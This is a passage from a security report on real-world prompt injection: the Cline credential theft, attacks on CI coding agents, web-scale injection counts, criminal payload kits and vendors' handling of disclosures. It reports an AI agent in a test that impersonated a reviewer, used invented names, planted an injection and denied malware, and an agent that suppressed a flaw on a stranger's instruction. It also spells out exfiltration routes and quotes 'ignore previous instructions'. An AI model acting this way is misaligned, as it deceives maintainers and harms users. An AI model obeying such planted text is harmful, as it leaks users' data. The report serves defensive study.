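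Several differences may explain why these rates are higher than in the email challenge, where nobody got secrets out of the OpenClaw assistant Fiu. Fiu ran on a different model, had been explicitly told not to change its own files because of an email, and soon learned to expect attacks. MemGhost was also a trained attacker with a more modest goal, which was to get an agent to save a fact from an email. Personal agents often should save such facts, so a model trained to refuse suspicious requests may be less likely to refuse this one than a request to reveal a file of passwords.

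The study assumes that users don't read the agent's memory files or its record of actions. That seems realistic for most people, but a company could automatically check each new memory and where it came from.

**Changing permissions** are a source of risk, not an attack. A connector links an assistant to another service, such as Slack or Dropbox. *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, by the security firm PromptArmor, tracked 2,517 connectors for Claude and ChatGPT from mid-May to the end of June and found that 931 changed. Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24. Twenty-one connectors that could only read data gained the ability to create, edit or delete it, and some of the new tools could send messages outside the company.

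A company might approve an agent because it cannot send data out, and a later update could add that ability without a new approval. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such changes. Most of the changes it counted were probably harmless, so the 21 read-only connectors matter more than the headline figure of a change every nine minutes.

**The tampered model** was attacked through its training data, not by prompt injection. ThreatCluster (2026) describes how Katie Paxton-Fear used ten malicious training examples, for under $100, to make a model run an attacker's code. Because the attacker changes the model before the victim downloads it, the victim's email and documents don't need to contain a payload, and defences that examine incoming text would not help.

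### The attack on Cline

Coding agents are the most likely source of real victims. They read text from strangers, run commands and often have access to credentials, and their output can end up on other people's computers. According to alexreed.srht.site, researchers also found a way out of the sandbox in Cursor, a coding tool, and functions in Antigravity, another coding tool, that its strict mode didn't cover.

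Cline is the case in which a real attacker reached users. The agent that sorted its bug reports, which Cline set up on 21 December 2025, used Anthropic's Claude and could run commands. Anyone with an account on GitHub, the website where Cline develops its software, could file a report. Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) explains how a stranger could get from a bug report to Cline's publishing credentials:

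1. The attacker files a report with an instruction in its title. Cline's software puts the title straight into the agent's prompt.
2. The agent installs a package named in the title, and the package runs the attacker's code. At this point the code has no access to the publishing credentials.
3. The code fills a storage area that Cline's automated jobs share with more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub deletes older files to make room, and the code puts tampered versions in their place.
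4. Overnight, the job that publishes test versions of Cline loads the tampered files. This job does have the credentials, and the attacker's code copies them.
5. The credentials for test versions also work for normal releases, so the attacker can now publish software as Cline.

Only the first two steps depend on fooling a model. Khan tried them on his own copy of Cline's project, and Claude followed the planted instructions every time. The later steps use a known weakness in how GitHub's automated jobs share files, which became easier to exploit in November 2025, when GitHub began deleting excess files immediately.

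Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and sent several reminders but got no substantive reply. After he published it on 9 February, Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong credential for npm, the public registry programmers use to install JavaScript software, and left the exposed one active. An anonymous person emailed Khan the next day, claiming to have working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced them all.

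Early on 17 February someone used the remaining credential to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The release was available for about eight hours, and installing it also installed OpenClaw.

**Injection probably played a role**, but this has not been proven. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's overnight jobs failed in a way that Khan recognised as a sign of Cacheract, a tool he had published for tampering with shared files. The failures are good evidence that someone used the later part of the route before Khan made the flaw public. They don't show how the attacker got in. Khan calls the agent "the most obvious path" but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it.

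Other accounts are more confident. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that the attacker exploited the same flaw, and Grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* adds that the attacker found and reused Khan's test code. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains how the agent could have exposed the credentials but doesn't identify the bug report responsible. Injection is still the best explanation, mainly because the agent would take instructions from anyone with a GitHub account and other ways to get the credentials were harder.

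Injection alone was also not enough. The attacker could use the credential on 17 February only because Cline had deleted the wrong one on 9 February.

**The number of people affected** is uncertain too. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* quotes the security firm StepSecurity's count of roughly 4,000 downloads of the tampered release. Grith's title describes these as 4,000 compromised machines, but automated systems often download packages, and one person may download a package more than once. Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, which confirms that the release reached some real computers. Cline has not published a count of installations.

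The harm appears to have been small. Cline compared the tampered release with the previous one and found that the only differences were the version number and the command that installed OpenClaw. It reports that nobody gained access to user data. Cline has a reason to play down the damage, but anyone who kept both releases can check the comparison. Its more widely used extension for code editors, with about 5 million installations, was not part of the attack.

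The attack was still an incident, because someone used Cline's credentials without permission and installed software on other people's computers without their consent. The AI Incident Database includes it. The main measurable harm was the work of removing OpenClaw, replacing credentials and checking every release from the previous two months. Cline has not said how much that work cost.

### Other automated code pipelines

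Many software projects use agents in a similar way, through workflow files that tell GitHub which jobs to run automatically. For *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub in September 2026 and found about 30,300 such files that refer to Anthropic's agent, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's. Not all of these projects are exposed, since some will run the agent only for trusted contributors or after a person approves the run.

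Isbarov and colleagues tested eleven attacks on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They ran the real workflows in temporary GitHub projects, so there were no outside victims. At least one serious attack succeeded against each agent.

Running real workflows instead of simulations made a large difference. In one attack, the payload is an instruction to print a file in which GitHub's software has stored an access token, a credential for the project. That file doesn't exist in a simulation, so the attack appears to fail. Of 14 attacks that worked on GitHub, the benchmark AgentDojo wrongly predicted that ten would fail, and two other simulators were wrong about all 14. AgentDojo was never meant to imitate GitHub, but the result is a reason to be careful with safety claims that rest on simulated tools.

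The most successful attacks used configuration files. A coding agent looks for a file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, in which a project's owners write standing instructions. An outsider who proposes a change to the code can include such a file in the proposal. The workflow then loads the proposed files, and before reviewing the change, the agent reads the outsider's instructions as though the owners had written them.

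| Model | Attacks that worked through the proposal's description or a bug report | Attacks that worked through a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Training seems to have helped most of these models resist attacks in a stranger's description of a change, but it doesn't help much when the surrounding software presents the stranger's text as the owner's. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted attacks by both routes, which supports the view that better models can contain the problem. However, each model faced only two attacks through configuration files, and each attack ran only five times. Isbarov and colleagues calculate that five failures in five runs are consistent with a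 success rate as high as 43.4%.

In one of the attacks, an outsider proposes code with a security weakness and includes a configuration file saying that another team checks code of that type. Claude flagged the weakness when the file was absent but left it out of its review when the file was included. The attack steals nothing, but if a maintainer relied on that review, the flawed code could reach everyone who uses the software, and the failure would look like an ordinary reviewer's mistake in the project's records.

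Without extra defences, all nine attacks that arrived through a proposed change worked. A one-line setting that stops GitHub's software from storing the access token reduced this to six, and the agent could still complete all five ordinary reviews in the test. Isbarov and colleagues recommend also limiting the agent's tools and removing text files such as CLAUDE.md before the agent starts. With all three defences in place, two attacks still worked and the agent completed four of the five reviews.

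Blocking the last two attacks required refusing automatic reviews to anyone outside a trusted list, which caused another ordinary review to fail. Open-source projects depend on contributions from strangers, so this restriction removes much of the reason for having the agent. The researchers have reported these flaws to the vendors, so some of the attacks may no longer work.

### An AI agent that planted an injection

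For its July 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute turned off the vendors' safeguards against hacking. The agent that planted an injection ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5. It searched GitHub for words related to its hacking exercise and found a real project it apparently mistook for part of the task.

Willison reproduces the institute's account of what followed. The agent proposed a change containing malicious code, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who approved it. It emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names. It also filed a false bug report, in which it instructed any coding agent that sorted such reports to download and run a script. In another message, which appeared to come from an automated tool, it told the next AI agent reading the message that the change was already approved.

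Someone suspicious of the code ran it in a sandbox, and the agent briefly had access to that sandbox. Someone else warned publicly that the proposed change contained malware, and the agent denied it. The institute reports that the attempts failed and that, as far as it knows, nobody suffered real harm.

The false bug report counts as exploitation in the wild even though no human planned it. The access to the sandbox is weaker evidence about injection, because it came from a person deliberately testing suspicious code and the institute's account doesn't describe any coding agent obeying the planted instruction.

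## What attackers are doing on the open web and in criminal markets

Anyone who publishes a web page can include instructions for the AI systems that read it, and thousands of pages do. Most of these instructions come from owners of ordinary websites who want to annoy, block or identify AI visitors. Criminals have planted some too, often alongside a scam aimed at people, but there is very little public evidence that the instructions have made them money.

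### One website in 87,000

The most detailed count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They also used Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet for connected machines, to find sites missing from the archive. They confirmed 15,387 injections across all three sources.

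The researchers searched Censys and Shodan specifically for pages with suspicious phrases, so only the archive gives an idea of how common injections are. The archive contained 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Those pages belonged to 285 hosts, or about one host in 87,000.

Many of the injections are near copies of each other. Khodayari and colleagues grouped those with similar wording into templates, and 54 templates account for 95% of the total. The most common tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and return random numbers. Another, which tells it to repeat a fixed phrase indefinitely, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the combined data, and almost always on only one page per host. One company or piece of software probably put it on all of them.

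Site operators placed 80.6% of the injections in the archive. More than half of these were in HTTP headers, information that a server sends with each page but browsers don't display. People and businesses posting on someone else's platform, for example with job adverts, placed 17.6%. The remaining 1.8% were in users' comments and posts. The content of the injections suggests that few of the site operators were criminals.

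| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page |
| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Include a set phrase in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Ignore previous instructions and do something else |
| Promote a product, site or person | 1,521 | 139 | Give only a positive review |
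| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt |

Some injections have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than 15,387.

Of the 13 attempts to steal data, nine targeted the system prompt and four targeted secrets such as access keys. One included an instruction for the AI to email its prompt data along with a limerick about cheese. Some of the disruptive injections could do more damage. The researchers found 157 that contain commands, some of which would delete a database or every file on a machine if an agent with enough access ran them.

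Some employers use the job applicant's trick on applicants. Their adverts tell any AI assistant that writes an application to start it with the phrase "I AM A BOT".

### What a keyword search misses

Khodayari and colleagues used a list of 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", to make searching over a billion pages practical. They collected phrases from research papers and published attacks, then generated variations by swapping in similar words. About half of the 31,206 matches were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The researchers removed these by grouping similar matches and inspecting them.

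This method can't find a payload inside an image, and it may miss one that uses another language or disguised wording. It also finds crude attacks more easily than subtle ones. The researchers report that 99% of the injections try to replace the model's task, but many of their search phrases describe that kind of attack, so the figure is weak evidence of how common subtler payloads are. A false statement about a refund, like those that Zhang and colleagues tested, would probably match none of the search phrases. A competent attacker has good reason to avoid wording that filters look for, so the search probably misses dangerous payloads more often than pranks. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound.

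The archive doesn't contain private email or shared documents, where many of the demonstrated attacks on office assistants began. It would also miss a site that shows its instructions only to AI agents, as Ayush Paul's site did with Claude.

Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese cloud provider, sent hidden instructions to a customer's agent. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), a developer found around the start of December that ordinary requests through the company's official command-line tool were returning a long text containing instructions for AI agents to provide the computer's login name and public internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task and operating instructions. The text was returned only when a request included the tool's exact identifying string, so an ordinary web crawler would not have received it.

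Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text, called it a measure against suspected automated abuse, and said it would stop sending such prompts. The developer supplied none of the requested information. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received data from anyone else, and nothing published so far suggests that it did. Like many site operators in the web data, the company was trying to identify automated visitors, but it asked for much more than a set phrase.

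### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work. They picked 100 differently worded injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials.

| Form of the page | Model obeyed | No usable answer | Model obeyed, leaving out failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
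| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |

Overall, the models followed the injected instructions in 81 trials, or 1.6%. Converting a page to plain text removes the styling that hides an injection, so the hidden line looks like any other sentence. When the code or structure remains, it contains clues that the line was hidden, and the rate in those trials was only 0.2% to 1.1%. The smallest models followed the instructions in 8.0% of plain-text trials, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups.

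Some of the rates are low because the full code of a page was too long for some models to give a usable answer, not because they resisted the injection. The last column of the table excludes those trials, and plain text is still clearly the riskiest form. That column may understate the risk from full code, though, because the small models had the most trouble with long pages and were also the most likely to obey.

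In six trials, the model warned about the planted text but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

The models in these trials had no tools, so a model that obeyed wrote something odd rather than sending data to an attacker. Most payloads were also crude. Attackers who could refine their attempts in laboratory tests have done far better against some models.

### Whether the problem is growing

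Google searched Common Crawl for the same kind of text and published its findings in April 2026. Its staff searched for well-known phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each match seemed out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. Most of the injections were pranks, requests about how to summarise the page, self-promotion or attempts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to send agents to a page that never finishes loading.

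A few injections tried to steal data or delete files, but they were unsophisticated. Google did not find significant numbers of advanced attacks, such as the data-theft prompts researchers had published in 2025. An attacker could copy one of those prompts in minutes, so a lack of skill does not fully explain this finding. However, vendors had probably blocked some of the published prompts by then.

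Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple the number in a year if it continued. Google gives no counts, so the increase could be only a few pages, and the mix of sites in the archive may have changed between editions. The archive also consists mostly of static pages and leaves out most social media.

Two scans from October 2026 are newer but narrower. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) examined 217 million server responses from the September edition of Common Crawl. Nearly 8,000 sites sent headers meant for AI systems, and almost all of these headers only pointed to another resource. Thirty sites sent injections, of which 22 were pranks. Andrews' employer, Signals Corps, sells security for AI agents, which makes the low count more credible. A week later the company reported on llms.txt files, which sites can use to describe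 themselves to AI systems. It found two injection attempts across 113,457 sites.

Neither scan repeated Google's search of page text, so they don't show whether the rise continued after February. Andrews also tested how three Claude models responded to instructions in headers. The models ignored them by default but acted on them in seven of nine runs when the user had told them to follow the site's directions.

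### Payloads attached to scams

Security companies have found more worrying examples by hunting for them. These are selected cases, so they are weak evidence of how common such attacks are. The companies also sell protection against such attacks, so they have an interest in making the threat look serious.

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the most elaborate case in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026). In December 2025 it reported a scam page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's code contained 24 injection attempts meant to make any AI system that reviews advertisements approve the page. Some of the text had a font size of zero or was placed far off the edge of the screen, and some was encoded or repeated in other languages. The page's creator had labelled the techniques in the code.

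In a heading, Unit 42 calls this the first real-world "bypass" of an AI ad review, but its researchers say they know of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a live ad-checking system. The page is therefore exploitation in the wild, but nobody has shown that it caused an incident.

The report describes twelve more cases. One payload is an instruction to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, another to buy running shoes, and a third to recommend a site that impersonates a betting company. Unit 42 grades severity by the harm a payload would do if it worked, so it rates a hidden comment containing an instruction to delete a database as critical even if no agent ever obeys it. The most common aim, in 28.6% of cases, was to make the AI produce irrelevant output. An instruction to print the word "cabbage" five million times appears in both Unit 42's report and Khodayari and colleagues'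 data, so adding the published counts together would count some payloads twice.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published its findings in the same week as Google. Forcepoint's report, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, presents ten payloads from live websites. Their aims included financial fraud, data destruction and theft of access keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Forcepoint calls the payloads "working attacks", but showing that they worked would require an agent that had obeyed one. Sewani more cautiously told Infosecurity Magazine that an AI browser that can only summarise pages is low-risk.

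The clearest attempts to take money appear in Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026. The security company found two campaigns, the first of which used what looked like documentation for a Python library called requests-secure-v2. Paganini (2026), in *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*, explains that the library was fake and the targets were AI coding assistants searching for it. SC Media reports that Zscaler traced the campaign to a GitHub account with ten repositories tied to similar sites. The sites asked agents for small payments, supposedly to settle a copyright dispute or download a market analysis. Small payments might be less likely to trigger a spending limit or catch the owner's attention.

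The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text was meant to persuade AI models that the imitation site was legitimate.

Coverage of the two campaigns blurred the difference between attempted and successful thefts. The title of SecurityWeek's *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments* suggests that agents had paid. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) goes further and claims "financial losses", but gives no victim or amount. The OECD's monitor had already recorded several demonstrations by researchers as real harm. SC Media describes the imitation of DeBank as unsuccessful. If the payloads in the first campaign name a cryptocurrency wallet, its transaction record should show whether any money arrived, though not whether an agent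 or a person sent it.

The fake advert, the betting site and the DeBank copy all make money from people. The injection only has to get the scam past an AI reviewer or make an AI assistant recommend it, so it can work on a model that has no access to email, files or payments. This is probably easier than using injection to steal from an agent directly. Such cases would also be hard to count, because a buyer who lost money on the glasses would report an ordinary online fraud.

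The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reports that Russia-aligned hackers put a prompt about a nuclear weapon in a malicious script to interfere with AI tools that analyse code, presumably by making the model refuse to continue. As with the advert, the injection was meant to help a conventional attack avoid detection.

### Tools from $150 a month

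Criminals can now buy software that writes injections for them. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, from July 2026, describes tools on closed criminal forums with subscriptions that start at around $150 a month. Proofpoint, an email security company, found four types for sale:

- **Email generators** add white text on a white background to a normal-looking message.
- **PDF generators** put instructions in the file. Proofpoint's example was a harmless-looking confidentiality agreement with a hidden order to send all spreadsheets to an outside address. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, found nothing wrong with it.
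- **Calendar generators** put the payload in a meeting agenda. The invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it, and an agent may read it when it summarises the day. One payload told the agent to upload data and then delete the prompt.
- **Web page generators** produce pages with hidden instructions. Sellers also plan to put payloads in online adverts, for example in the written description attached to an image.

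Unlike most of the injections in web archives, these tools target the kinds of agent that hold valuable data. But an advert on a criminal forum is weak evidence that a product works. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and doubts whether an agent would act on one of the PDF payloads, because of where the text sits in the file. It has not seen criminals use hidden text in emails regularly or on a large scale. Proofpoint markets defences against prompt injection, so it has a commercial reason to warn of future attacks.

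Even while announcing a new threat, Proofpoint researcher Yaniv Miron said that the vast majority of reporting on prompt injection still comes from research and speculation (Tarre, 2026, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*).

### Why most criminals still target people

Proofpoint's explanation, much like Javier Rando's, is that deceiving people still works well enough. A stolen password is also more dependable than an injection. It usually works on the first attempt, gives the thief access to everything in the account, and is easy to sell. An injection can fail at several steps, and the attacker may never learn which step failed.

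The cost of the tools is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Reported losses from phishing and spoofing averaged about $1,100 per complaint in the FBI's 2025 figures. One theft of that size would pay for seven months of a $150-a-month subscription. If the tools worked well against ordinary targets, they should sell quickly and produce visible victims. The shortage of known victims suggests that success is still rare or that few targets are worth attacking, unless investigators are missing most of the thefts.

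A hypothetical campaign of 100,000 emails illustrates what would have to change for injection to match phishing. If one recipient in 1,000 falls for ordinary phishing, the criminal gets 100 victims. If 5% of recipients have an agent that reads their mail and can send data out, and 0.4% of those agents follow injected instructions, injection produces 20 victims. It would match phishing if 25% of recipients had such an agent. But if vendors reduced the share of agents that follow the instructions to 0.04%, injection would produce only 40 victims even if every recipient had one.

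Google expects the balance to shift towards attackers. AI systems are more valuable targets now that they can do more, and criminals are using agents to automate their work. During the UK AI Security Institute's test, an agent filed a false bug report that no person had to plan or write, which gives some idea of how little human effort an attempt could take. But automation also makes ordinary phishing easier, so it doesn't necessarily favour injection.

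A stronger reply is that criminals can use both methods at once. An email can contain a phishing message for the person and hidden text for the agent, and adding the hidden text takes almost no effort. Paganini notes that the sites in Zscaler's report catch people as well as AI agents. In the made-up campaign, a criminal who used both methods could reach up to 120 victims instead of 100. The hidden text would be worth adding even while injection alone worked much less well than phishing, provided that it didn't make spam filters more likely to block the email.

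On this reasoning, injection would spread first as an extra line in existing scams, where it would be easy to overlook if the scam also fooled people. Repeat customers for the $150 tools, or stolen data for sale that only an agent could have reached, would be much better evidence of a working criminal trade than more adverts or payloads on web pages.

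## How AI vendors handle reports and fixes

Researchers have found most of the known injection flaws, and in most cases there is no sign that a criminal found them first. Whether a flaw is fixed before criminals use it therefore depends largely on how the vendor responds to the researcher's report. Between December 2025 and August 2026, vendors' responses ranged from switching off the affected feature on the next working day to more than two months of near silence.

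### From report to public notice

Atlassian's AI assistant, Rovo, can search Jira and Confluence, the Atlassian products that companies use to track work and store internal documents. The security firm Varonis found that a link to Rovo could carry a prompt in its address. If a logged-in employee clicked the link, Rovo would run the prompt with that employee's permissions, gather data and send it to the attacker inside the address of an image. In a test, the attack extracted a private access key from Confluence.

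According to The Hacker News (2026), the report went through Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, in which vendors pay outsiders for finding flaws. It received a priority of P2, the second-highest of five levels, and a $6,000 bounty. Atlassian changed its servers on 8 July, and the reporter confirmed that the attack no longer worked. Varonis published its analysis on 7 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*.

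Like the Agentforce flaw, the Rovo flaw has no CVE, probably because customers had no update to install. A CVE would have left a public record that Rovo was vulnerable for a time. Without one, a company that used Rovo before July might learn of the flaw only from the security press.

Many reports never get that far. PromptArmor, the firm that tracked changes to connectors, reported a way to get data out of Notion's AI on 24 December 2025. According to PromptArmor, Notion's programme closed the report as "non-applicable" five days later. Willison notes in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* that xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, closed a set of Johann Rehberger's earlier reports as "Informational". Rehberger then found a way around one of the protections, and three volunteers reproduced the leak on the first try. He writes in Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* that the method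 exposed users' chat messages and internet addresses, but xAI saw no practical impact and closed that ticket too.

Prompt injection reports are hard to triage. There is often no faulty line of code, and an attack that worked for the researcher may fail when the vendor's staff try it. The obvious response is to attribute the problem to the model's general limitations, which nobody on the security team is responsible for fixing.

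### Which reports earn money

OpenAI has the clearest written rule for prompt injection reports. In March 2026 it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty alongside its existing security programme (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty covers third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive data or take a harmful action, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. It excludes jailbreaks.

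A threshold saves staff from investigating flukes, but 50% is high for this kind of attack. A payload that worked on 5% of attempts would not qualify, yet it could hijack 50 out of 1,000 agents that read it. Chance also affects whether reports near the threshold qualify. An attack with a true success rate of 50% will succeed fewer than five times in ten runs about 38% of the time.

In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced Google's separate reward programme for AI flaws, which started on 6 October 2025. The programme's examples of qualifying reports include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker, according to OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. SecurityWeek reports that the top basic rewards are $20,000 for changing a victim's account or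 data in a flagship product and $15,000 for stealing sensitive data.

Google paid $890,000 for reports of AI flaws of all kinds in 2025, $390,000 of it through the new programme, according to heise online's *Google*. That is about 5% of the $17.1 million it paid for all flaws that year. In its first year of accepting reports on generative AI, it had paid a little over $50,000 for more than 140 reports, about one in six of which led a product team to make changes (Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*). Neither total separates injection from other AI flaws, and payouts could rise simply because Google has more AI products to attack.

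It is harder to tell which prompt injection reports Anthropic treats as security vulnerabilities. Rehberger reported that a planted instruction could make Claude upload a user's data to an attacker's Anthropic account. As he recounts in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, the company closed the report within an hour as out of scope, then confirmed that data exfiltration is in scope. In March 2026 he reported an image whose hidden text made Claude save false memories about its user. The attack worked in five of ten runs on Opus 4.7. Anthropic closed that report as a "safety issue" and encouraged him to send it to a different address, where he never got a reply (Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*).

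On this evidence, Anthropic treats a leak as a security flaw and a corrupted memory as model behaviour. The false memories in Rehberger's test were harmless, for example that the user was an astronaut who liked ice cream. A false memory that an agency's invoices need no approval would be harmful, but under the same distinction a report of it would go to the same address, which did not reply.

Microsoft has responded to a broader range of reports. It issued CVEs for EchoLeak, the Copilot Studio flaw and the set of Copilot flaws that Rehberger described, all of which could expose data. It also opened two cases for Håkon Måløy's attack on Word, which can falsify a document without leaking anything. The attack still worked when he published it after 144 days.

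### Four reports compared

| Product | Date of report | Vendor's response | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman | 5 December 2025 | Disabled the features on 8 December and released a first patch the next day | Fixed |
| Claude's web-fetch tool | Not public | Removed the ability to follow links on fetched pages; paid no bounty | Fixed |
| Grok | 3 June 2026 | Acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix | Still worked on 19 August |
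| Atlassian Rovo (planted file) | 23 May 2026 | Assigned a case number | Still worked at publication on 5 August |

**Superhuman** makes an email program with an AI assistant. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack that began when a user asked for a summary of recent mail. One unopened message contained instructions for the assistant to put the contents of the other messages into the address of a Google Form and display that address as an image. When the user's browser tried to load the image, it submitted the form to the attacker. A single reply from the assistant leaked parts of more than 40 emails.

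PromptArmor reported the flaw to Superhuman on a Friday night, and Superhuman acknowledged the report the same day. On Monday the company escalated the report and switched off the vulnerable features before it had a proper fix. It patched other parts of its products by 18 December, received further findings on 5 January and addressed them by 11 January. The two companies disclosed the flaw jointly on 12 January. This timeline comes from PromptArmor, not Superhuman, but PromptArmor has bluntly criticized slower vendors, which makes its praise somewhat more credible. Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, also credited Superhuman with treating the flaw as a high-priority incident.

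A loophole in Anthropic's web-fetch tool let Ayush Paul's site learn a user's name, city and employer by having Claude click through an alphabetical directory. dyb reports in *The Read-Only Lie* that Anthropic confirmed the problem through the bounty company HackerOne and removed the link-following. Willison (2026) reports in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Anthropic paid no bounty because, it said, its own staff had already found the flaw.

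Vendors normally refuse to pay for a flaw they already know about, since otherwise they could pay many times for one discovery. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's claim that it already knew about this one. If the claim is true, Anthropic had left a known leak open in a live product for a period it has not disclosed. The refusal also gives the next researcher less reason to report privately and wait.

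Grok leaked data when a user asked it to summarise a malicious web page. The security firm Adversa AI had encrypted the page's instructions so that filters could not read them, and Grok decrypted them with its own code tool. It then sent out the user's name, rough location, subscription tier and every prompt in the conversation. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) reports that xAI acknowledged the firm's report in June but did not answer follow-ups on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August, eleven weeks after the first report, and the firm published its findings the next day without the working payload. SpaceX, which bought xAI earlier in the year, did not respond when The Register asked for comment for its article *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*.

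PromptArmor found a different flaw in **Rovo** from the one Varonis found. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, an employee uploads a document with hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo adds the contents of tickets and internal documents to the attacker's web address and opens it. Atlassian assigned a case number and thanked PromptArmor. The firm followed up on 4 June and 29 July, heard nothing more and published after 74 days.

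Atlassian closed the link flaw in Rovo in July while the other report was waiting, so it was clearly able to fix Rovo that summer. The Hacker News could not establish whether the July change affected the second attack. Neither Atlassian nor xAI appears to have announced a fix since August, though either may have made one quietly.

Four cases are too few to rank the vendors, and they are not a random sample. A researcher whom a vendor ignores has a strong reason to publish, while a quick, quiet fix may never become public. The cases do suggest that the difficulty of the fix does not explain why some vendors were slower than others. Superhuman and Atlassian both had an assistant that would load a web address it had built from private data, yet Superhuman had a first patch within four days.

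### Why a fix usually closes one exit

To steal data by prompt injection, an attacker must get malicious instructions to the model, the model must follow them, and the data must get out. Vendors respond to a report by blocking the route the data took, because that is the easiest step to stop. They can't stop strangers from sending email, and retraining a model takes time and only makes it less likely to follow the instructions. Blocking the address the data is sent to takes a small change to ordinary software, and the vendor can test the fix by rerunning the researcher's attack. The vendor then closes the report, though the model is just as vulnerable to injection as before.

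Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) compares this to putting a guard rail on a dangerous bend instead of banking the road.

Fixes often fail because the list of approved addresses includes sites that attackers can use. Superhuman's software already blocked images from unknown sites, but it allowed Google's document domain, where anyone can create a form and read the responses. More than three months after the Superhuman flaw became public, PromptArmor also used a Google Form to extract emails from OpenAI's Codex. PromptArmor says OpenAI has since fixed the Codex flaw.

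ChatGPT had a similar gap in 2025. Willison explains in *The Summer of Johann* that it allowed images from a domain where Microsoft's cloud customers can open their own storage and log every request. He also reports that Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers, so an attacker could have it upload the victim's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Rehberger had already carried out a similar attack on Claude's code tool.

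In each case the designers approved a domain because they trusted the company that runs it. The company was trustworthy, but it rents or gives space on the domain to anyone. Whether data leaks depends on who can read it at the other end, and designers can't tell that from a domain name.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send emails to its user's own inbox without asking for approval. These emails could contain images from outside sites, and opening an email sent data to whoever ran the site. A successful injection could use this to leak download links for the user's files.

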